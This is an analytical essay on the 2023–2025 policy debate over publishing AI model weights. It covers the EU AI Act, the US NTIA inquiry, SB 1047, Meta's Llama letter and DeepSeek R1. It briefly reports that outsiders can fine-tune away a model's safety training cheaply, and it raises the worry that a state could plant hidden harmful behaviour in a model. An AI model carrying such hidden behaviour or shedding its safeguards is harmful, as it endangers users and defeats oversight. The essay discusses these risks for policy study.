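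Their answer to the Linux comparison is the most important step in their argument. When volunteers find a flaw in Linux, the maintainers write a patch, and most users install it because the flaw threatens their own machines. A dangerous ability in an AI model threatens people other than its user, so someone who wants to use it has no reason to install a safer version, and nobody may know how to remove the ability cleanly. Defenders then have to protect possible targets, such as hospitals or water systems, where repairs are slow. Letting more people examine the model helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders aren't guaranteed to gain more.

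They then looked for other ways to get each benefit of openness. Auditors could study a model through special access on the developer's servers. Developers could reward outside testers for reporting flaws, and could release a model in stages to leave time to watch for misuse. Giving the public a say in how companies run their models could spread power more widely. They also argued that governments should oversee release decisions where the stakes were high enough.

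The argument is weakest on who would provide these substitutes. A researcher given special access instead of the weights needs permission from a company that may dislike the findings. The proposals for public influence were also largely untested, whereas anyone could already download Llama 2. Seger and colleagues showed that there are other ways to get the benefits of openness, but not that companies would offer these alternatives without a law requiring it.

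At the end of September, a small group of protesters took the same concern to Meta's office in San Francisco. Holly Elmore, who organised the protest, accused the company of "irreversible proliferation", a phrase borrowed from debates about nuclear weapons. The protesters wanted Meta to stop releasing weights. They were more concerned about its practice of releasing each new model than about what Llama 2 could do.

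LeCun answered such critics mostly on social media. He told Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three researchers who had warned about AI, that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of the technology. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he considered this the most dangerous outcome imaginable. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules that would protect their own companies. In a post quoted by Verdict, he also argued that if AI systems come to hold all human knowledge and culture, people everywhere must be able to contribute to them.

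The charge about motives has some merit against companies that sell closed models, but not against Seger and colleagues, who had no model to sell. Meta also had a commercial interest in making its rivals' product cheap. LeCun's worry about concentrated power is more serious, and it would remain even if every safety researcher were disinterested, but it is not a reply to the point about patches. The underlying disagreement was about how dangerous the next few models would be. LeCun thought language models were far too limited to threaten humanity, and someone who believes that has little reason to accept the drawbacks of keeping them closed.

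### Two letters in one week

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the day before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. The statement calls for investment in open approaches that would support independent research, public scrutiny and new companies. It describes the belief that only tight private control can protect society as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It names no addressee and does not ask for any particular law.

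Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) counted more than 1,500 signatories a week later, and the total reached 1,821. The signatories were a more varied group than Meta's. LeCun and founders of the French AI company Mistral signed, but so did the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and other persistent critics of large technology companies. Other signatories included Bruce Schneier, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who had copied GPT-2.

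Such breadth limited what the signatories could agree on. They acknowledged in the text that they held differing views on how developers should manage and release open models, which was the question in dispute. The statement also treats "public access and scrutiny" as one thing, although an auditor can be given access to a model without the public being allowed to download it. Seger and colleagues could therefore have accepted most of the statement while opposing the release of a dangerous model.

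Andreessen Horowitz organised the other letter, addressed to Biden, and the firm's Martin Casado made it public on 3 November. A small group of investors, founders and academics signed it, including LeCun and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. They objected that the order defined powerful models so broadly that small companies would face duties only large ones could meet. Casado added that open source was the only way to keep software safe and free from monopoly.

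The complaint about small companies was weak as applied to the order's main reporting duty. That duty covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. A start-up would have needed more than 180 times as much computation to come under the rule. The signatories had more reason to worry about a separate passage, which required the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. That passage had no computing threshold and could lead to new restrictions. Mozilla, by contrast, welcomed the inquiry as a chance for a more careful policy. The inquiry went ahead the following year.

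### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December with about 50 companies, universities and research bodies to support openness in AI. Members included AMD, Intel, the Linux Foundation and Stability AI. They planned to share testing tools, encourage hardware for open models and lobby policymakers. EleutherAI and Mistral, whose models had more permissive licences than Meta's, were not members.

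The Alliance did not clearly define "open", which made it easier to join but harder to hold to any commitment. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the launch that critics increasingly saw the word as marketing. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* attacked the two founders' treatment of workers, citing a lawsuit by content moderators in Kenya. Meta's labour record has little bearing on whether anyone should publish weights, but the missing definition matters because a member could keep its best model closed and still promote the Alliance's cause.

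### What the AI Act finally exempted

In November, France and Germany objected to the planned rules for foundation models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who signed the Mozilla statement, agreed with the two countries in *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI, Actors Reach Accord on AI* (2023) and thought they had derailed the Act. The negotiators still reached a deal on 8 December, and the law came into force in August 2024.

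The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose models" and gives their developers four basic duties. They must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. A developer who charges for the model does not qualify.

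The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Training the largest LLaMA took about one-eighteenth of that amount, but training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took almost four times that amount. Developers of models above the Act's threshold must meet all four basic duties, whether or not the models are open. They must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though theft hardly matters once the weights are public.

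A separate exemption covers finished AI systems released under open licences. It does not apply to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, to practices the Act bans, or to systems such as chatbots that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

The six organisations behind the July paper did well overall:

| Request in the July paper | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | The introductory text lists what open-source components include |
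| Protect shared development and public repositories | Posting components in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from them |
| Support a central AI Office | The Commission set one up, with powers over general-purpose models |
| Let the research exemption cover limited real-world testing | Refused: such testing stays outside the exemption |
| Set different duties for different foundation models | Granted, with lighter duties for open models below the computing threshold |

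They got more than they had asked for on the last point. They had offered to accept documentation and risk assessment duties for every foundation model, but the Act requires neither from an open model below the threshold. LAION's April request for proportionate rules also succeeded. Its September request failed because the Act regulates models directly as well as their applications. The Commission took longer to act on the computing centre. In February 2025 it announced plans for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each and compared the project to CERN, but it did not reserve them for open models.

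Meta gained less than the volunteers did. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said a licence is not free and open-source if it excludes users above a certain size or requires some users to get a separate commercial licence. Llama's licence fails that test because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, and the terms Moonshot AI later attached to Kimi K3 appear to fail it too.

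## 2024: the US inquiry, Zuckerberg's letter and SB 1047

On 21 February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, opened the inquiry into published weights that President Biden had ordered the previous October. NTIA asked about risks, benefits and possible rules in its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Biden's order defined "dual-use foundation models" as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said in its announcement that models with published weights could spread innovation, but "that same accessibility also poses serious risks".

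### Google and xAI publish weights

Google released Gemma, two small open-weight models, on the day the inquiry opened. In *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, Kahn (2024) presented the release as a challenge to Meta and Mistral. The models had 2 and 7 billion parameters and could run on a laptop or desktop, while Google kept its much larger Gemini models closed. Google's own licence banned certain uses, and the company called Gemma "open" rather than "open source". Within a month, outside developers had adapted Gemma to 15 Indian languages.

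Elon Musk's company xAI followed on 17 March by releasing the weights of Grok-1, an early version of the model behind the chatbot it sold to subscribers of the social network X. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, accusing it of abandoning its founding promises, so he had an obvious reason to do this. xAI posted the 314-billion-parameter model as a torrent under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Eleven days later the company announced Grok-1.5 and kept its weights private.

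Neither company gave away its best product. Gemma was too small to replace Gemini, and xAI was about to replace Grok-1. A seller of closed models loses little by making releases like these, and they do not show whether it would publish a model that customers would otherwise pay for.

### What the companies told NTIA

NTIA received 332 comments, including ones from OpenAI, Google (*Response to Request for Comment*, 2024), Meta (2024) and Hugging Face (2024). Meta and Hugging Face answered the agency's questions one by one. All four companies opposed a general ban, but they had different plans for more capable models.

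| Company | Risk from open weights at the time | More capable models | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limited, because even its own best models did not rate as especially risky | Test for catastrophic risks first, including after fine-tuning | Support voluntary testing and strengthen outside defences |
| Google | Lower than the benefits for many open models | Presume against publishing the weights of some | Help set standards and fund research on open models |
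| Meta | Generally reduced by openness | Decide case by case, sometimes starting with researchers | Agree common tests and avoid broad restrictions |
| Hugging Face | Similar to other software in most cases, with intimate imagery the most pressing exception | Consider design, data and documentation as well as test results | Target harmful uses, whether the model is open or closed |

Google went furthest towards restriction. It suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents" before publishing the weights. This would give them time to notice misuse while they could still stop it. It would also suit Google commercially, because the company sells API access. A period without major incidents on an API is limited evidence that the weights are safe to release, because API users face filters and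 account bans that users of downloaded weights do not.

OpenAI wanted developers to assess any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether they planned to publish it or sell access. It would have exempted cheaper models, since testing could take up much of a small developer's budget. OpenAI argued for keeping models on its own servers by citing a recent case in which it and Microsoft had found and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines.

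OpenAI also expected today's frontier abilities to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did, so it proposed screening synthetic DNA orders and giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models. That expectation is a good reason not to treat secrecy as a permanent solution. It is also a reason to delay some releases, because defenders need time to prepare.

Meta argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer and that closed ones create "an illusion of security", since their weights can leak. It admitted that a developer can't issue patches for an open model as it would for ordinary software. It also said that not every model should be open, citing two of its own that it had held back: Audiobox, a speech generator that could imitate people's voices, and a model that reconstructed images from brain activity. Besides the risks, it said, publishing a model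 might make no business sense "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training it.

Hugging Face was the most specific about when open weights are worse than an API. It named three conditions: the attacker needs fine-tuning that the API does not offer, software can easily recognise the harmful output, and the API's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If an API cannot detect or block the misuse, keeping the weights private does little to prevent it. Hugging Face considered sexual images made without the subject's consent the most serious present harm, and noted that the models used to make them were far smaller than those the inquiry covered.

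The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of the other comments. EleutherAI warned that restrictions would have significant drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. Microsoft asked officials to consult open-source communities and adjust rules that hurt them. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to distrust warnings from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. That suspicion fits Google's proposal better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's would have required the same testing for open and closed models.

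In a March 2024 policy essay, Anthropic, which sells only closed models, said it considered most existing models safe to publish. It doubted that every frontier model could be published safely, and wanted outside tests to inform the decision.

Two safety groups filed more worried comments, though their dispute with other commenters was mostly about future models. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) agreed that current systems probably could not cause a catastrophe, but said that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or rule out hidden ones afterwards. Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

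Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, drafted a letter from civil society organisations, the *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process March 25 2024* (2024). It was more specific than Mozilla's 2023 statement because it asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. Most of the companies asked for the same.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had just turned that phrase into a method. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines:

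marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the method's six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
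5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Several commenters discussed phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose a small gang wants to send personalised emails to thousands of office workers. Gangs have done this for decades without language models, and Google reported blocking more than 100 million phishing attempts a day. Companies already have spam filters and can require a second proof of identity, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

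The added risk depends on what the gang would otherwise use. An open model saves labour and fixes bad grammar compared with writing emails by hand, but its advantage over a closed model is smaller. A fake request from a manager looks much like a real one, so an API filter would often miss it, and the case fails Hugging Face's second condition. A seller of API access could still notice thousands of similar requests and close the account, but nobody can do that to a gang running its own copy.

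Meta went further, arguing that language models "do not necessarily increase this cybersecurity risk" because harm occurs only when somebody acts on the email. That doesn't follow, because the number of victims is the number of emails delivered multiplied by the share of recipients who fall for them, and a model could raise either. Meta's argument about defence was more convincing, since login checks work regardless of who or what wrote the email, and language models are good at spotting phishing. The main unknown is how much more often people fall for personalised messages. The marginal risk over closed models looks modest, but it isn't zero. NTIA later decided that phishing and similar tricks might be the largest near-term cyber risk that open weights added.

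Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk for most misuses, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed had often studied different steps in assessing that risk. For example, one researcher might show that a model gives dangerous instructions, and another that a library also provides them, without either measuring how much the model increases the risk.

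Critics accepted the comparison but objected to how developers might use it. Google warned that a developer could release a model mistakenly believing that it added little risk, and discover its other abilities only later. The baseline also changes with every release, so small increases in risk can add up, as with the staged versions of GPT-2. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, and that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow because later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A developer can partly address these objections by also comparing its model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, and by repeating the test as people improve the model.

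### NTIA chooses to monitor

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) appeared on 30 July. The agency considered three policies: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It chose monitoring, judging the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to show that they would never be appropriate.

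The agency found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It noted that a weapon-maker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as instructions. But it did not accept that the release of one unsafe open model justifies releasing another, and wrote that governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike.

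For each danger, officials would choose warning signs, set thresholds and decide in advance how to respond. In NTIA's example for weapons, they would measure how much education a person would need to build one with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If somebody with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials from a supplier with no legal checks, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person needed materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government could choose not to act.

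A restriction has to come before an open-weight model reaches the threshold. NTIA therefore recommended testing the leading closed models, since open ones tend to match them later. It called the time between the two the "policymaking runway", and commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the medical AI company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI said it had shrunk from 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5. The GPT-2 figure is wrong, because OpenAI published that model's full weights after nine months. But open models of GPT-3's size took about two years to appear, so the interval had probably become shorter. EleutherAI thought it was unpredictable because open developers depended on funding that "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals".

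If the time available to respond was only eight months, NTIA's inquiry was too slow. It took nine months from Biden's order to the report, and produced only recommendations. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after someone had released the dangerous model.

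The definition of a dual-use model was also already out of date. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was too small to meet the definition, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. NTIA recommended considering measured abilities, training data and other features alongside size. Monitoring was a reasonable choice on the evidence of mid-2024, provided it was funded. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order less than six months later.

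### Zuckerberg's letter

A week before the report, on 23 July, Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, was the first open-weight model that could plausibly compete with the best closed ones. Mark Zuckerberg published a letter with the release, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, which began as a free alternative to the closed versions of the Unix operating system and eventually replaced most of them. He expected future Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

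The letter first addresses developers, who Zuckerberg said wanted to train models on their own data, keep that data private, avoid dependence on one supplier and pay less. He said the 405-billion-parameter model cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The Llama 3.1 licence newly allowed distillation, so companies that could not afford to run the largest version every day could still use it to train a smaller one.

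These benefits were real but not equally available. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 GB, more than a server with eight 80 GB chips can hold. Meta supplied a version at 1 byte per parameter, which does fit. A small firm would probably rent the model instead of running it on its own server, and give up some of the privacy.

The Linux comparison also leaves out how Linux improves. Programmers send their changes to the maintainers, who combine them into the next version. A company that fine-tunes Llama has no similar way to merge its new weights into Meta's. Outsiders can send Meta bug reports and better tools, but Meta alone decides whether to train another model and what to publish.

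Zuckerberg argued that open models would benefit the world by spreading power beyond a few companies, and that wide scrutiny would make accidents less likely. He thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to stop individuals who deliberately misused them.

That argument is strongest where defenders can respond with the same tool, such as a model that finds and repairs software flaws faster than attackers exploit them. It is much weaker for biology, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Extra chips may help researchers design a vaccine, but manufacturing and distributing it takes months.

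He also rejected the claim that closed models would keep the technology from China, saying that spies could easily steal a file small enough to fit on a thumb drive. A one-terabyte drive would hold the 810 GB of weights. But a thief may fail or be caught, while publication lets every government download a copy on the first day. The risk of theft is a good reason to protect closed weights better, but only a partial reason to release them.

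### Why Meta could give Llama away

The letter is most persuasive when it discusses Meta's own interests. Zuckerberg complained about years of building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone, and did not want a rival to control the AI that Meta's products would need. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and advertising did bring in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2023.

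Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other. Cheap petrol helps sell cars. The software developer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay that clever companies therefore try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. AI models are a complement to Meta's social networks, since they help people make posts and advertisers make ads, but they are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic.

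Most of the cost of a model is in training it, and Meta intended to pay that anyway for its own apps. The remaining decision was roughly this:

release if benefits to the main business > lost model sales + help to rivals

Meta had almost no model sales to lose by releasing Llama's weights, and its licence limited the help to rivals by requiring the largest companies to ask permission. Meta also hoped that outside programmers and chip makers would make Llama cheaper to run. Zuckerberg said that the company had already saved billions by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. If Llama increased Meta's advertising revenue by 1%, the company would take in about $1.3 billion more a year.

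A free model also limits what competitors can charge. Several companies can host it, and competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of running the machines. A closed developer must charge more to recover its training costs, and customers will pay more only if its model is clearly better. Zuckerberg accused closed providers of lobbying against open models because such models undercut them, but he did not say that limiting competitors' prices was a goal.

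By the same calculation, Meta would stop publishing models if it had more to lose, either because it had started selling access to them or because it had built one that gave it a large lead. Zuckerberg's claim that one release gives away little advantage assumes that rivals have something similar. His letter did not commit Meta to publishing its next model. He had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that he would not publish a model if its abilities had changed so much that publishing it seemed irresponsible, and a year after the letter he wrote that Meta must be careful about what it opened.

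### SB 1047

California's legislature was meanwhile considering SB 1047, a bill that would directly affect such releases. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and he later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have to write a safety plan, test for "critical harms" and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. These harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

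SB 1047 would not have covered Llama 3.1, because training its largest version took only a little over a third of the bill's computing threshold. But Meta's next model could easily have exceeded the threshold, and the bill's duties extended to copies and modified versions. Wiener amended the clauses that most worried open-weight developers, mainly in June and August.

| Original clause | Developers' fear | Amended version |
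|---|---|---|
| The developer must be able to shut down the model fully | Nobody can switch off copies on other people's machines | The duty covers only copies the developer controls |
| The developer answers for modified versions | A stranger's fine-tuning could make the developer liable | Responsibility passes to anyone who spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model |
| The developer gives "reasonable assurance" of safety | Nobody can prove that a model will never help with a disaster | The developer takes "reasonable care" |
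| False statements to the state could count as perjury | Engineers could face criminal charges over a wrong prediction | Only civil penalties apply |

The first amendment removed the shutdown problem, but the second left much of the liability problem, because harmful fine-tuning can be very cheap. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to expect such fine-tuning and could not have relied mainly on a model's refusals. They would have needed good evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities even after such fine-tuning, the test OpenAI had recommended to NTIA. This would have been a heavy burden for developers of models with those abilities, as Wiener intended. Developers of other models would mostly have faced the expense of testing and uncertainty about what a court would consider reasonable.

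Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would discourage open release by making developers responsible for what others did with their models. Y Combinator organised a letter against it from more than 100 start-ups, and eight members of Congress from California, all Democrats, asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the shutdown rule and the liability would harm open-source work and university research. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill, had invested in her start-up. Li's objection to the shutdown rule applied more to the earlier drafts than to the amended text.

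OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that a state law could slow progress and drive engineers out of California. Yet in its comment to NTIA, OpenAI had said that developers should test models of about this cost for catastrophic risks, which the bill would have required.

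Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July it had offered support only if Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and removed the state's power to punish poor safety practices before any harm occurred. He accepted much of this. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. So the leading closed developers did not act together to suppress open competitors, contrary to what some opponents of the bill suspected.

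Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also wrote in support, calling the bill a minimum for effective regulation. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked Newsom to sign it. Musk backed it too, although his company had published the weights of Grok-1.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Open-weight developers therefore avoided the liability they had feared, though the veto did not settle whether they should be liable. Newsom objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, took no account of where people used a model, and so could give the public a false sense of security. His objection was similar to NTIA's doubt about counting parameters,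 but almost the opposite of the opponents' complaint that the bill reached too far.

### Microsoft joins Andreessen Horowitz

On 1 November, four days before the presidential election, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz published a joint statement, *AI for Startups*. Satya Nadella and Brad Smith signed for Microsoft, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz for their firm. They asked lawmakers to regulate only where the benefits of a rule exceed its costs, and to focus on how people use and misuse AI. They also asked governments to protect the choice between open and closed models, and to let AI developers learn from data as freely as people do.

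Both partners could profit from open-weight models. Although Microsoft backed OpenAI, it also rented out open-weight models, so it could earn money whether customers chose open or closed models. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in many start-ups that built on open-weight models. The statement did not address what should happen to a model that gave real help with a weapon. Google, NTIA and Wiener had all considered restricting the release of such models.

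## 2025: DeepSeek R1 and the changes of position that followed

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only the previous September, and charged a high price for access. DeepSeek (2025) posted R1's weights for anyone to download, along with six smaller models and a paper describing how it had trained them.

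By the end of 2025, OpenAI had published open-weight language models for the first time since GPT-2, and Meta was reported to be building a closed model. The US government, which had asked in 2024 whether to restrict open weights, now wanted more American open-weight models.

### What R1 was and how it compared

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and described this as a change of policy. It told developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and extended that permission to outputs from its paid API. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

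DeepSeek claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", and on most tests the claim held up. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. R1 was slightly behind on competitive programming and about four points behind on graduate-level science questions. The difference in price was much larger. VentureBeat listed o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, against $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, which made o1 about 27 times as expensive. These prices don't measure the companies' costs, and OpenAI's included whatever margin it could charge while it had no competitor.

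The paper mattered as much as the weights, because it explained how to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single numerical result. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward for being correct and for following the required format, and DeepSeek then compared it with the rest of the group:

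advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 each, and all 16 follow the format. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones, without anyone having to supply worked solutions. The AIME score of an early version trained only this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 with some human-style examples and further rounds of training.

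V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, based on the parameters used for each token, puts its training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047. R1's reasoning training added more, but not nearly enough to reach 10²⁶, so a law with that threshold would not have covered the most important open-weight release of the period. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Investors took this figure as a sign that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

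R1 also shortened the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA had called the policymaking runway. Commenters in 2024 had mostly put this lag at six months to a year and a half. R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first let customers use a version of o1.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on o1's answers, and Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, reported "indications" that it had. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not deliberately added any in the final phase of that training. This denial covers V3's basic training but not every later step, so it doesn't settle the matter. If the suspicion is right, keeping o1 closed did not stop a competitor from copying some of its abilities.

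The same revision acknowledges that outsiders can fine-tune a public model until its safety training no longer works. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as much safer when combined with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which people who download the model are not obliged to run.

### Why Liang Wenfeng gave it away

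DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his reasons six months earlier in a Chinese interview, which ChinaTalk published in English as *Deepseek*. Liang ran High-Flyer, a large hedge fund that funded DeepSeek. He said that the company's problem had never been money, but the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

The interviewer asked how a company could protect itself if it published its best ideas. Liang answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to come up with the next idea. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work and a company known for publishing attracts good people. He also wanted to publish because Chinese firms had spent thirty years applying technology invented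 elsewhere, and he wanted them to contribute to it. Asked whether DeepSeek would become closed as OpenAI had, he said no, because building a strong technical community came first.

In these answers, Liang does not mention safety as a reason for or against openness. He also does not mention the Chinese state, which American officials soon treated as really responsible for the release. His claim that openness cost nothing is plausible for a laboratory with a rich parent and little interest in selling cloud services. It would be false for OpenAI, whose revenue depends on customers being unable to get the same model elsewhere. Whether it stays true for DeepSeek depends on who funds the company. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* later drew on leaked minutes in which Liang explained to investors how a company with open weights makes money, a question he could dismiss in 2024.

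### The first reaction in Washington

Nine days after R1 appeared, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Read literally, it could have made downloading R1 a crime. Hawley had questioned Meta in 2023 about how fraudsters and spammers might use its leaked LLaMA model, but he was now worried about the country the model came from. The bill did not pass. Two House members, one from each party, proposed the narrower step of keeping DeepSeek's app off government devices.

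OpenAI made a similar argument in more detail on 13 March, when its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent the company's response to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. He wrote that R1 was at best equal to several American models and mattered mainly "as a gauge of the state of this competition", because it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that the United States had spent years trying to keep out of its allies' networks.

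Lehane then sorted countries into tiers. Those in the top tier would have the freest access to American AI, and in return might have to ban Chinese chips and Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". His argument doesn't distinguish between using DeepSeek's own service and running its models elsewhere. Chinese law can oblige the company to hand over what people type into its app or send to its API, but not the text that an American hospital feeds into a copy of R1 on its own machines, because DeepSeek never receives it. His other worry, that Beijing could order DeepSeek to build something harmful into a model, does apply to downloaded weights, and nobody has a reliable way of ruling it out. That risk is a much stronger reason to keep such models out of power stations than to ban them in universities.

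Lehane was relaxed about American models. He called open versus closed "a false choice" and wanted open American models to be readily available abroad so that other countries would build on them. A year earlier, OpenAI had told NTIA that developers should test any very expensive model for catastrophic risks. It now proposed a purely voluntary partnership with the government that would protect participating companies from state laws like SB 1047.

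### OpenAI goes back to publishing weights

Sam Altman had already signalled a change on 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, when someone asked him in a Reddit question-and-answer session whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. He replied that the company was discussing it, and wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". Willison (2025) quotes the rest of the answer, which newspapers often left out. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority". He had not yet promised to release any weights.

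On 31 March, Altman promised an open-weight reasoning model within a few months. He added that OpenAI would not "do anything silly" like excluding services with more than 700 million monthly users, a reference to Meta's licence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave the commercial reason for the release. He said customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, control response speed, run models on their own premises and keep full control of their data, and that an API could not offer all of this.

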